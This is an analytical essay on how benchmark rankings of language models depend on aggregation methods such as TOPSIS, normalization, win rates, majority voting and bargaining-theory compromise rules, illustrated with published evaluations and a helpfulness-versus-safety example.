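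In *RankLLM*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used TOPSIS to compare six language models on sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive, neutral or negative). They gave each model two prompts, one that asked directly and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought), which made twelve alternatives. Each alternative rated 1,000 Twitter comments on each of three topics, ten times. Two graduate students supplied the reference answers.

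| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Distance from the students' answers |
| Compliance | How often answers follow the requested format |
| Consistency | How often the model repeats its most common answer |
| Miscalibration | Difference between the first answer and later ones |
| Robustness | Whether typing errors in the prompt lead to missing answers |
| Stability | Variation in the time taken |

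Deviation is the only criterion that measures whether the answers are right. Xue and colleagues applied range normalization and entropy weights, which depend on how the scores are spread, not on what users need. The table shows where five of the twelve alternatives ranked, including on a public validation dataset.

| Model and prompt | AI | Football | Politics | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
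| GPT-4-turbo, chain of thought | 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| GPT-4-turbo, direct | 7 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GLM-4, direct | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, chain of thought | 8 | 6 | 8 | 1 |

Xue and colleagues praise GPT-4-turbo's performance on all three topics and report "similar trends" on the validation set, but the validation results confirm little more than ERNIE-Lite's poor performance. The alternative that won two of the three topics came tenth on the validation set. The rank correlations between the validation set and the three topics are 0.38, 0.58 and 0.58, but they fall to −0.07, 0.28 and 0.27 without ERNIE-Lite, which came last everywhere with both prompts.

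Xue and colleagues suggest that the public dataset's coarser labels explain the differences. The method may also have contributed. On the validation set, GPT-3.5-turbo had a closeness of 0.9975, DeepSeek-V3 had 0.57, and no other alternative exceeded 0.12. TOPSIS produces this pattern when one alternative is far ahead on a heavily weighted criterion. Xue and colleagues took reciprocals of miscalibration and stability so that higher values would be better, which gives a very large score to a model whose answers hardly vary. Range normalization then pushes the other models' scores towards zero.

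### Fifteen ways to rank text embeddings

Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings*, tested how much the ranking method matters. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers so software can compare texts by meaning. The MTEB leaderboard ranks these models on hundreds of datasets, and their scores are usually summarized as a plain average.

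Gjorgjevikj and colleagues treated each dataset as a criterion for ranking models. They used five ranking methods: a weighted sum, TOPSIS, VIKOR and two versions of PROMETHEE II, which compares alternatives in pairs. They combined each method with three sets of weights and applied the resulting 15 schemes to nine tasks in five languages. They also varied the datasets by grouping datasets that produced similar model rankings and keeping one from each group.

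Some conclusions held under every scheme and selection of datasets. The model bge-m3 ranked first at matching translated sentences in all five languages, and llama-embed-nemotron-8b was the only model that consistently ranked in the top ten across tasks in all five. When Gjorgjevikj and colleagues counted only first places, consistency was limited to two of the nine tasks.

The order of the whole list was less stable. Correlations with the MTEB leaderboard varied widely by task.

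| Task | Correlation with the leaderboard |
|---|---|
| Classification | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| Matching translations | 0.85 to 0.98 |
| Pair classification | 0.65 to 0.77 |
| Retrieval | 0.50 to 0.92 |
| Clustering, English | 0.45 to 0.72 |

Agreement was lowest overall for English, which has 67 datasets, against 17 to 25 for the other four languages. With more datasets, the schemes' rankings can differ in more ways. German, Spanish and Hindi each have only one clustering dataset, so every scheme ranks models by their score on it, and the schemes would agree whichever models were compared.

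### Best model 1, worst model 0

Range normalization is also common on leaderboards that never mention decision methods. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tests how well ten open-weight models build prediction programs for four competitions from the website Kaggle, with time limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds. For each competition and time limit, it takes each model's median result over five runs and rescales the medians so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A model's final score is the average of its best rescaled result in each competition.

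This step discards the size of the gap between the best and worst models. The last-place model loses a full point both in a competition to forecast foot traffic, where errors at 1,200 seconds ranged from 0.065 to at least 0.108, and in another competition where many models were within a few ten-thousandths of 0.0562.

One weak model can also shrink the rescaled differences among the strong ones. In a competition about bank customers, the leading models scored around 0.92 to 0.93 on a measure of predictive accuracy, and one model scored 0.813. If that was the lowest score, a lead of 0.001 adds 0.009 to the rescaled result, compared with 0.125 if the lowest had been 0.920.

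Using each model's best time limit can also hide differences between models' results. In the bank competition, MiniMax-M2.1 led at 240 seconds with 0.9267, and GPT OSS 120B led at 1,200 seconds with 0.9280. Both get a full point, although the second result is better. Pinchuk states that the scores are relative to the models in each setting, and publishes several other aggregations, some based on ranks.

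### Scaling between reference models

A developer can make the scale independent of the list by naming two reference scores. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, rescales model m's score s on evaluation e as

z = (s − f) / (h − f),

where f is the score of a model that the developers want at least to match, and h is the score of a stronger model that serves as the current target. Results below 0 or above 1 stay as they are. The developers averaged the results within categories, such as safety and instruction following, and then averaged the categories. A benchmark in a category of two therefore counts five times as much as one in a category of ten.

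As Beam improved, the developers replaced the upper reference with stronger models. Suppose the lower reference scores 60 on both helpfulness and safety, and the upper one scores 80 on both. The developers then switch to an upper reference that scores 95 on helpfulness and 80 on safety.

| Model | Average with the first upper reference | Average with the second |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | **1.150** | 0.764 |
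| Birch | 1.100 | 0.779 |
| Cedar | 1.000 | **0.786** |

The order reverses because the helpfulness divisor has grown from 20 to 35, so a point of safety is now worth 1.75 points of helpfulness instead of 1. Raising the helpfulness target makes each point of helpfulness count for less, which is probably the opposite of what the company wanted. This matters for Beam because the developers used the overall score both to compare versions and as a target for improvement. Reflection AI warns that these scores are directly comparable only when they use the same references, and it held the references fixed within each comparison.

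When two reference points are close together, dividing by the gap between them magnifies noise. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) scores models by how much of the gap between a baseline model and a panel of human solutions they close. When the baseline is within 0.10 of the maximum, it switches to the plain difference. This prevents extreme scores but creates a jump at the cut-off. A model that beats the baseline by 0.02 gets about 1.18 if the baseline scored 0.89, and 1.02 if it scored 0.91.

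The choice of human reference can matter even more. On one task about momentum in tennis, 10 of 11 outstanding human papers reached one conclusion, and the eleventh, which the designers had reproduced, reached the other. When scored against all 11 papers, a model that agrees with the majority gets 0.909, and one that agrees with the reproduced paper gets 0.091.

Other benchmarks subtract the score that random guessing would earn, then divide by the gap between that score and a perfect one. Like any fixed endpoints, these two scores still determine how much a point on one test counts relative to a point on another. Guessing earns 50% on questions with two options and 25% on questions with four, so a percentage point on a two-option test counts 1.5 times as much as one on a four-option test.

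*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) applies a similar correction to bad behaviour, using each base model's rate of misalignment before further training. A rise from 10% to 28% counts the same as a rise from 50% to 60%, because each covers a fifth of the distance to 100%. *Scientist World* (2026) instead fixes a group of reference models at publication. The spread of their results sets the unit for each measurement, so models added later cannot change the unit.

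### From win rates to mean scores

Counting wins avoids the need to rescale scores. A model's mean win rate is the share of other models it beats on each test, averaged over the tests. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) used it in HELM, their framework for evaluating language models. HELM is now in maintenance mode, according to its documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic*, a leaderboard announced in December 2025, reports mean scores instead, but the announcement gives no reason for this choice.

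The running example suggests one good reason, which is that a model's mean win rate depends on which other models are on the list. Ash, Birch and Cedar all have a mean win rate of 50%, because helpfulness and safety rank them in opposite orders. If the company adds Elm, which scores 94 for helpfulness and 40 for safety, Ash rises to 67% while Birch and Cedar stay at 50%. The three models' mean scores of 83, 82 and 80 don't change.

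Mean scores also have a drawback, because they count a point on every test equally. HELM Arabic averages seven benchmarks, one of which covers safety, so a point of safety counts as much as a point on a grammar test. The winner did not depend on the use of mean scores. Arabic.AI's LLM-X had the highest score on six of the seven benchmarks, and it would also have had the highest mean win rate unless at least six models beat it on the seventh. Because Arabic.AI helped produce the leaderboard, it is especially useful that CRFM publishes every request and response.

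### When the choice hardly matters

In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 800 financial tasks that required calling software tools. They scored each model on nine metrics and averaged the scores. To see whether the ranking depended on this average, they dropped each metric in turn, changed the balance between groups of metrics, and replaced the mean with the median. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order.

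Thirteen models make 78 pairs, and each reversed pair lowers tau by 2/78. Five of the nine deletions left the ranking unchanged, and the other four each reversed one pair, lowering tau to 0.974. Switching to a different AI judge had a slightly larger effect, reversing two pairs and lowering tau to 0.949.

The published scores allow harsher tests of the ranking. Range normalization with equal weights puts all 13 models in the same order. Ranking by Chebyshev distance from the best scores keeps Claude Opus 4.6 first and changes the top seven only by swapping second and third.

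This stability arises because FinTrace's metrics rank the models in fairly similar orders. An AI judge supplies six of the nine metrics, and models that do well on one usually do well on the others. If every metric ranked the models in the same order, each model would dominate the next, and any method that respects dominance would return that order.

Step efficiency, which is higher for shorter sequences of tool calls, ranks the models differently. The weakest model, Qwen-3.5-9B, scores a perfect 1.000 because it barely uses the tools. Cao and colleagues' rebalancing raised this metric's weight only from 11.1% to 16.7%. If a buyer who cares about cost gives it half the weight and splits the rest equally among the other metrics, OSS-120B rises from eleventh to fourth and Qwen-3.5-9B from last to ninth, ahead of the far larger Qwen3.5-397B. The published ranking is therefore robust for people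 whose priorities roughly match its metrics, but not for people who care strongly about step efficiency. The same is likely wherever capability conflicts with safety or cost.

Rank correlations can also miss changes in the size of the gaps between models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* therefore checks both the rankings and the gaps. Across 15 combinations of thresholds, the typical variation in a model's score was between 3% and 12% of its average, except for one model whose average was almost zero.

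### Diverse tasks and unstable rankings

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmark*, treat models as candidates in an election and tasks as voters. They measure diversity by how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models, and sensitivity by how much irrelevant changes affect the overall ranking. Examples of irrelevant changes in Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), a software package for such tests, are adding weak models and altering a metric in a way that should not matter.

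Zhang and Hardt examined seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine ranks. They found that more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive to irrelevant changes, and that existing rankings were highly unstable.

A designer could make a benchmark more stable by removing every task that ranks the models differently from the rest, but the remaining tasks would mostly repeat one another. A stable ranking may therefore mean only that the tasks all measure the same thing. A company that wants to know about both helpfulness and safety also needs to know where the tasks rank models differently.

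The analogy with elections brings in a famous result. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn several rankings of three or more options into one. He proved that no rule can accept every possible set of rankings and also meet three conditions:

- If every voter prefers A to B, so does the result.
- No single voter always decides.
- The order of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks those two.

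The theorem doesn't apply to mean scores because they use the sizes of the gaps between models as well as the rankings. Combining those gaps into one score requires an exchange rate between criteria.

### When a majority of metrics gives a coherent ranking

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) instead treats metrics as voters, ranks one model above another if more metrics favour it, and examines when this produces a coherent result. Its main data come from HELM's results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For formal logic, three of the models have these results.

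| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Ranking these models by majority vote across the three criteria therefore produces a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Averaging the ranks prevents cycles but allows rank reversal, in which adding a model changes the order of the others. On world history, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already ranked, moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, below two models it had previously outranked. Gordienko and colleagues found similar reversals in 44 subjects.

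They identify three conditions, each of which rules out cycles. The first two also require an odd number of metrics.

1. **Single-peaked rankings.** The models can stand in a line so that each metric has a favourite and likes models less the further they are from it in either direction. With three models, this means that at least one of them never comes last. In the formal logic example, each model comes last once.
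2. **Group-separable rankings.** Any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and every metric ranks one whole group above the other, although metrics may disagree about which group is better.
3. **Near-consensus.** Any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

Gordienko and colleagues tested many combinations of models and metrics. With three metrics at a time, they got the following results.

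| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Majority gives a coherent ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The first two rows are weaker evidence for majority voting than they look, because the accuracy metrics nearly always agree. They differ only in how much extra text or odd formatting they tolerate. Two of them can outvote the efficiency metric, which makes the coherent result little more than a ranking by accuracy. The third row tests a real trade-off better, and there majority voting failed to give a coherent ranking about one time in five.

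A coherent ranking can still imply an unreasonable trade-off between metrics. On formal logic, majority voting ranks GPT-3.5 above GPT-4 because GPT-3.5 answers 0.08 seconds faster with slightly shorter output, even though it is 25 points less accurate. Majority voting counts how many metrics each model wins and ignores the size of each win.

This method can't rank Ash, Birch and Cedar, because in each pair one model is more helpful and the other is safer. If the company added a third metric, such as speed, that metric would break every tie. The overall ranking would then match the ranking on that metric, so whoever chose it would in effect choose the winner.

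When no condition holds, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking directly whether the majority result is a coherent ranking, then looking for a model that beats every other, and finally reporting a shortlist. The shortlist is the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. It is less convenient than a single winner, but it leaves the final choice to someone who can say what they value. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine learning results, only four met a condition, but 40 gave a coherent ranking and another 21 had a model that beat all the rest. Of the other 19, 18 gave a shortlist smaller than the full list of models.

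### What a ranking should disclose

Readers can check a ranking, or replace its choices with their own, only if the publisher provides enough to recompute it:

1. The original scores of every model on every criterion, with the number of test questions or a margin of error. The text of *RankLLM* credits GPT-4-turbo's success on politics to the chain-of-thought prompt, while its table credits the direct prompt, and without the underlying scores a reader can't tell which is right.
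2. The conversion for any criterion where less is better, such as subtraction or reciprocals.
3. The constants in the normalization. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* lists the base rate for each model and behaviour so that readers can check its divisors. A ranking that uses reference models should name them and date each change.
4. The weights, where they came from, and the exchange rates they produce in the original units.
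5. The formula that combines the criteria, including any exponent, the value of v in VIKOR, and the treatment of ties and missing scores.
6. The rule for including models, and whether a new entrant changes the scores of earlier ones.
7. The results under other reasonable choices, including at least one that gives much more weight to a criterion on which the models rank differently.

The fourth item is the hardest for readers to work out themselves, and it can be short. For Ash, Birch and Cedar, one sentence giving the range of exchange rates at which each model ranks first would be enough.

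## When distance from an ideal is a defensible measure of value

A ranking's exchange rates reveal its assumptions, but readers still need a reason to believe that the model closest to the ideal is best. Zeleny took that claim as an axiom. Economists and decision theorists have looked for more basic principles to support it. The case is much stronger when the distance combines different people's shortfalls than when it combines shortfalls in qualities such as helpfulness and safety.

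### Criteria as members of a group

Yu's original paper, *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, was about groups of people, and it treated each shortfall from the ideal as one member's regret. Distance from the ideal is easy to defend as a measure of value in this setting. Nobody would object if everyone could have their best outcome at once, so it makes sense to get as close to that as possible.

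Yu and Leitmann list the properties that Yu proved. Several of them depend on the exponent p.

| Property | p = 1 | p between 1 and infinity | p infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other outcome dominates the winner | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Only one outcome wins | Not guaranteed | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Members in identical positions get the same | True of at least one winner | Yes | Yes |
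| Removing losing options leaves the winner in place | If the ideal stays the same | If the ideal stays the same | If the ideal stays the same |

The second and third rows assume that the possible outcomes form a convex set, as they do when the group can toss a coin between any two of them. Suppose two people divide 100 points, so the ideal is (100, 100). At p = 1, every division has a total shortfall of 100, so giving everything to one person ties with an even split. At any higher p, the even split alone is closest to the ideal.

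Yu and Leitmann also equate simple majority rule with p = 1. If a voter's regret is 1 when their side loses and 0 when it wins, siding with the majority minimizes total regret.

These properties are attractive for a developer who has to serve several groups of users with one model, but less so for a trade between helpfulness and safety. The weights also change meaning when the criteria stand for people. *Shared value economics* (Salas-Molina, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Bistaffa, 2020) uses them to represent bargaining power, such as a corporation's power over its workers. Such weights may help predict what a group will decide, but they don't show that the decision is good.

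Members of a group can also refuse to take part. Yu therefore kept only the outcomes that give every member a utility of at least zero, the least they would accept, and calculated the ideal only from those. Suppose one team in the company cares about helpfulness and will not accept a score below 85. This rules out Cedar and lowers the ideal from (96, 80) to (96, 74). Ash now falls short by 4 on safety and Birch by 6 on helpfulness, so Ash wins for every p. Keeping Cedar's safety score in the ideal would make Birch win at p = 2 and at p infinite, even though the team would never accept Cedar.

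Yu and Leitmann dropped this restriction for a single decision maker, calling it "an unnecessary nicety". The restriction seems useful in that case too, because a company that would never release a model as unhelpful as Cedar has little reason to measure other models against Cedar's safety score.

### Bargaining from a fallback

Bargaining theory starts at the other end, with what people get if they fail to agree. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can cooperate in several ways and proposed four conditions for a solution:

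- **Efficiency.** No available outcome is better for both.
- **Symmetry.** If the problem looks the same from both sides, both get the same.
- **Scale invariance.** Changing the zero or the unit of one person's utility does not change the agreement.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If some options disappear but the agreed one remains, it is still the agreement.

The only rule that meets all four conditions picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two people's gains over the fallback. Nash defended the last condition by arguing that two people who consider a bargain fair should be willing to rule out other bargains in advance.

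Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced that condition and arrived at a different rule. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, explains their objection, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose two people each have a fallback worth 0 and a best outcome worth 100, and they can choose (100, 0), (75, 75), (0, 100) or any mixture of these. Nash's rule gives them 75 each. If (100, 70) becomes available, the second person can get at least as much as before, and usually more, whatever the first person gets. Yet Nash's rule now selects (100, 70), so the second person loses 5 points.

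Kalai and Smorodinsky's monotonicity condition forbids this. With the other three conditions, it leads to the efficient outcome at which

(x₁ − d₁) / (a₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂) / (a₂ − d₂),

where x is the outcome, d the fallback and a the ideal, again calculated only from outcomes that both would accept. Each person gets the same share of the largest gain they could have hoped for. In the example, both now get about 77.

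This rule minimises the Chebyshev distance from the ideal, once the analyst divides each shortfall by the gap between the ideal and the fallback. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, extended it to larger groups by maximising the smallest share, then the next smallest, and so on. The rule is probably the best argument for measuring value by distance from the ideal, but it violates independence, since a new option can move the ideal and so change the agreement.

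Suppose a helpfulness team and a safety team must agree on which of Ash, Birch and Cedar to release, and the company keeps its old model if they don't. No model gives the two teams equal shares, so the discrete version picks the one whose smaller share is largest.

| Old model's scores | Ash's shares (helpfulness, safety) | Birch's shares | Cedar's shares | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (70, 60) | 100%, 50% | 77%, 70% | 38%, 100% | Birch |
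| (70, 20) | 100%, 83% | 77%, 90% | 38%, 100% | Ash |

Nash's rule makes the same two choices. If the company could split its requests between models, it could give both teams 73% in the first case by sending about 10% to Cedar and the rest to Birch.

A less safe old model leads to a less safe replacement. This makes sense when two teams are bargaining, because the safety team has more to lose if the talks fail and so has to settle for less. But it is perverse as a judgement about values, because an old model that answers most harmful requests is no reason to care less about safety in the next one.

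Helpfulness and safety have no built-in fallback outcome, because they are not parties to a negotiation. Vartiainen (2007) cites a proof that no social choice rule satisfies the standard axioms of bargaining theory, and proposes a rule that selects a reference outcome together with the solution. Anyone who applies the bargaining axioms to a choice between values therefore has to supply a reference point, because the values don't provide one.

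### Measuring up or measuring down

In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff (2019) describes negotiating over $5 million of savings with a company 2,000 times the size of his own. The larger company asked for 80%, arguing that money mattered so little to it that it needed a larger share to benefit equally. Nalebuff's side replied that a company that cared so little about money could easily give up 80%. The larger company measured gains from the fallback, while Nalebuff's measured sacrifices relative to the ideal.

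Nash's axioms can give different answers depending on which of these two starting points is used. In Nalebuff's example, Abe and Bea divide a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it and Abe wants only two-thirds. The table also shows the results of two other rules.

| Rule | Abe's share of his ideal | Bea's share of her ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Nash's axioms applied to gains | 75% | 50% |
| Nash's axioms applied to sacrifices | 50% | 67% |
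| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 60% | 60% |
| Largest total of the two shares | 100% | 33% |

The last two rules give the same answer whether we measure gains from the fallback or sacrifices from the ideal. If each person's scale runs from 0 at the fallback to 1 at the ideal, the total sacrifice is a constant minus the total gain, and the largest sacrifice is 1 minus the smallest gain. Nalebuff shows that, under a weaker version of Nash's axioms, any efficient rule that does not depend on the starting point must lie between these two. They are the compromise solutions for p = 1 and p = ∞, so his result gives some support to the range of solutions between them, at least in bargaining. Experiments have not settled which starting point people prefer. One that he cites came closer to equal sacrifices, and another came closer to equal gains.

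Voorneveld and van den Nouweland, in *An Axiomatization of the Euclidean Compromise Solution*, describe the same contrast as a duality, which they credit to Conley, McLean and Wilkie. A compromise method starts from a desirable but unreachable point and works down to the nearest feasible outcome, while a bargaining method starts from an undesirable point and works up. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule combines the two by using both points.

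The duality does little to justify any particular distance method, because so many bargaining rules can be expressed in terms of distance. Pfingsten and Wagener (2003), in *Bargaining Solutions as Social Compromises*, show that any bargaining solution that is efficient and leaves nobody worse off than the fallback minimizes or maximizes the distance from some reference point, for a suitable definition of distance. The choice of a particular distance therefore has to be justified by the axioms behind it.

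### The axioms behind straight-line distance

Voorneveld and van den Nouweland found six axioms that together single out the compromise solution with p = 2. Many other compromise solutions share five of them:

- No other option dominates the chosen one.
- If criteria could swap places without changing the set of possible outcomes, they all get the same score.
- Removing losing options changes nothing, as long as the ideal stays the same.
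- Adding a constant to a criterion shifts the solution by that constant.
- If every non-dominated option has the same score on a criterion, the analyst can ignore that criterion.

The sixth axiom concerns scale. Suppose the company can divide 10 points of shortfall between safety and helpfulness. By symmetry, it chooses 5 and 5. If it then counts safety in half-points, every safety shortfall doubles, and the axiom requires the ratio of the safety shortfall to the helpfulness shortfall to fall from 1 to one half.

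| Rule | Shortfalls in the new units (safety, helpfulness) | Shortfalls in the old units |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| p = 2 | 4, 8 | 2, 8 |
| p infinite | 6.7, 6.7 | 3.3, 6.7 |
| Any scale-invariant rule | 10, 5 | 5, 5 |

The axiom that distinguishes p = 2 from the other exponents therefore requires a change of units to change the decision by a particular amount. It is hard to see why anyone would accept this axiom before accepting straight-line distance. Nash required the opposite, as did Kalai and Smorodinsky. Rachmilevitch (2012) explains in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that their rules treat utilities as numbers without concrete meaning, while rules such as equalising losses assume that one person's unit is comparable with another's. Unscaled distance methods also assume that units are comparable. This is reasonable if the analyst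 has already converted every criterion into a common unit, such as expected harm, but then adding up the harm would usually be simpler.

The theorem also covers only convex sets, so it does not apply to a list of three models unless the company can mix them. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) studies bargaining without mixtures and allows a rule to return several solutions. *Axiomatizations of the Euclidean compromise solution* (2011), by Voorneveld, van den Nouweland and McLean, gives further sets of axioms for p = 2 based on consistency, which requires a rule to give matching answers to related problems.

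A developer who fixes the ideal at (100, 100) can appeal to a different result. According to Voorneveld and van den Nouweland, Rubinstein and Zhou showed that independence of irrelevant alternatives and a stronger symmetry condition lead to the option closest to a fixed point. The stronger condition applies to sets that are symmetric about any line through that point, not only the line on which all criteria are equal. The result again assumes that a one-point difference in score means the same amount on every criterion.

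### Asking for the trade-off directly

Utility theorists doubt that anyone needs a distance. In their 1976 book on decisions with several objectives, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa recommend asking people which trades they would make, then looking for a formula that fits the answers. To choose among Ash, Birch and Cedar, the company could ask itself whether it would give up Ash's extra 6 points of helpfulness for Birch's extra 4 points of safety, and then another 10 points of helpfulness for Cedar's further 6 points of safety. If it would make the first trade but not the second, it prefers Birch.

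A distance with a finite exponent reproduces such preferences only under special conditions. If preferences change smoothly with the scores, four are enough:

1. The ideal and the scales stay fixed when the list of alternatives changes.
2. The overall value is a sum with one term for each criterion. With three or more criteria, the exchange rate between two of them then can't depend on the level of a third.
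3. The exchange rate depends only on the ratio of the shortfalls. Measured from (100, 100), it has to be the same at (90, 80) as at (99, 98).
4. A point on a criterion never becomes more valuable as the score approaches the ideal.

Together these force the compromise programming formula and leave only p and the weights to choose. The company can test each one. At p = 2, for example, raising safety from 70 to 71 reduces the squared shortfall by 59, while raising it from 99 to 100 reduces it by 1. If every harmful answer does the same damage, both gains should count equally, and p should be 1. If attackers keep trying until they find a request that the model will answer, closing the last gap may be worth more than any earlier gain, which no distance with p of at least 1 can represent.

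Yu and Leitmann use geometry to argue that compromise formulas assume too much. They consider all the directions in which the scores could change from any given outcome. With two criteria, dominance classifies half of these directions as better or worse. Knowing that a point of safety is worth between one and three points of helpfulness raises this to about 85%, and a compromise formula with a finite p classifies practically all of them. With six criteria, dominance classifies only 1 direction in 32, so someone who knows nothing about the exchange rates would rely on the formula for the other 31.

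Axioms for utility functions tend to lead to formulas other than distance from an ideal. Bossert and Peters (1998), in *Multi-Attribute Decision-Making in Individual and Social Choice*, derive additive and multiplicative rules for a single person and use them to justify generalised utilitarian and Nash rules for groups. *Group Decision Making Using Cardinal Social Welfare Functions* shows that some "reasonable" conditions restrict a group's welfare function to special forms, and discusses which kinds of decision those conditions suit.

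A company can ask direct questions about three models but not about every model that training might produce, so it needs a formula to extend a few answers to the rest. Compromise programming is a reasonable candidate if the company believes gains matter more where performance is poor, and if the exchange rates the formula implies agree with those answers.

### The compromise set as a bracket

Ballestero and Romero's *A theorem connecting utility function optimization and compromise programming* (1991) proves that in an economy with two goods, under suitable conditions, the option with the highest utility is one of the compromise solutions. An analyst who doesn't know the utility function could then search only the compromise solutions between p = 1 and p = ∞, a range Salas-Molina and colleagues describe as a landing area for the best choice. In *Generating well-behaved utility functions for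 compromise programming* (1996), Alonso Morón, Romero López and Romero Ruiz Del Portal looked for utility functions that satisfy a weak condition guaranteeing this result.

Such a guarantee can work with two criteria and a smooth front that curves outwards. Suppose that the decision maker's exchange rate matches the one the weights imply whenever the weighted shortfalls are equal, and that they value a criterion more the further it lags behind. The weighted shortfalls are equal at the solution for infinite p. If the front's exchange rate there is better than the decision maker requires, they will move towards the p = 1 solution. They will not go past it, because beyond that point the front's rate is worse than the weights imply, and they would be giving up more of the criterion that already lags.

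So the weights must already contain the right exchange rate for balanced outcomes. With equal weights and no rescaling, the option closest to (96, 80) is Ash for p = 1 and Birch for infinite p. A company that values every point of safety at two points of helpfulness should choose Cedar, which is outside the bracket formed by Ash and Birch. According to Salas-Molina et al., Ballestero himself later proposed separate bounds for investors with a particular bias towards profit or risk. The company has to find out roughly how it trades off the criteria before the theorem can narrow its search.

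*Utility functions*, a 1997 article, makes a more modest connection by relating compromise programming to a utility function with a separate term for each criterion. It writes this function as a Taylor series, which approximates a smooth function near a chosen point by adding terms in the distance from that point, the distance squared and so on. If the point is the ideal, the first terms are weighted shortfalls, as at p = 1, and the next are weighted squares of the shortfalls, as at p = 2. A mixture of the two can therefore approximate many different preferences close to the ideal. Ash's safety score is 30 points short of 100, so the approximation may be poor there.

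### Values that share no scale

Some philosophers, notably Joseph Raz, argue that certain values are incommensurable, so two options can be such that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Suppose a company can't say whether Birch or Cedar is better. If they were equally good, raising Birch's helpfulness from 90 to 91 should make Birch better. But the company may still be unable to say which is better, which suggests they weren't equally good. A single distance from the ideal can't represent this case, because two distances are either equal or one is smaller.

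The best reply is to replace the exact exchange rate with a range. Suppose a point of safety is worth between one and three points of helpfulness, and the company calls one model better than another only if it wins at every rate in that range. Cedar beats Birch above a rate of about 1.67 and the improved Birch above about 1.83. Both figures fall inside the range, so neither comparison has a winner. The range can still rule out some models. A model that scored 97 for helpfulness and 60 for safety would lose to Ash at every rate in the range, although Ash does not dominate it.

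*Compromise by “multimatum”* (2026) looks for a common scale in probabilities. In its example of two Roman consuls, comparing their utilities directly would be suspect because each may use a different scale, so the paper considers how likely each consul would be to end up worse off under a random default. If the default were a random choice among Ash, Birch and Cedar, the chance of getting something worse than Birch would be one in three for both teams. For Ash and Cedar, that chance would be two in three for one team and zero for the other. Birch is the balanced choice, but with three equally likely models these chances depend only on how each team ranks the models. They therefore ignore how large the differences between models are, and they can change when a model is added to or removed from the list.

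If the range leaves three models and a company must release only one, it can use a distance to choose among them, provided it treats the result as a way of deciding and not as proof that the chosen model is better.

### Rights as limits

Another objection is that some claims restrict what anyone may do, however much good would come of it. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights are "side constraints" on action rather than goals to promote. If a model helps someone stalk a former partner, better answers to other users' cooking questions do not compensate the victim, but a distance with a finite p can let those answers offset the harm.

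Raising p to infinity, which gives the Chebyshev distance, does not help. That distance depends only on the criterion furthest from the ideal, which may not be the one that involves rights. Suppose one model scores 70 for helpfulness and 95 for safety, and another scores 71 and 72. Their largest shortfalls from (100, 100) are 30 and 29, so the second ranks higher, even though it scores 23 points lower on safety and only one point higher on helpfulness.

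A better reply is to apply the limits before measuring any distance, as Yu did when he excluded outcomes that some member would refuse. The company removes every model that breaks a limit, recalculates the ideal from the remaining models and finds the one nearest to it. Strict priorities in goal programming have a similar effect. The limits may depend on information that is missing from the table of scores. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes a long-standing criticism that Nash's model treats two negotiations as the same whenever their payoffs are the same, even if they differ in other respects. Similarly, a safety score of 74 does not show whether the failures were mild profanity or help with stalking.

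Risk makes this reply harder to apply. None of the three models refuses every harmful request, so a rule that no model may ever give a harmful answer would exclude them all. Allowing some failures requires choosing a threshold, and whether Birch qualifies depends on whether it is set at 74 or 75. The right itself doesn't determine that number, so whoever chooses it must consider what a stricter limit would sacrifice. Limits on the company's own conduct avoid much of this difficulty. A company can promise never to train a model to help with stalking, or never to release one without testing for it, and keep that promise completely.
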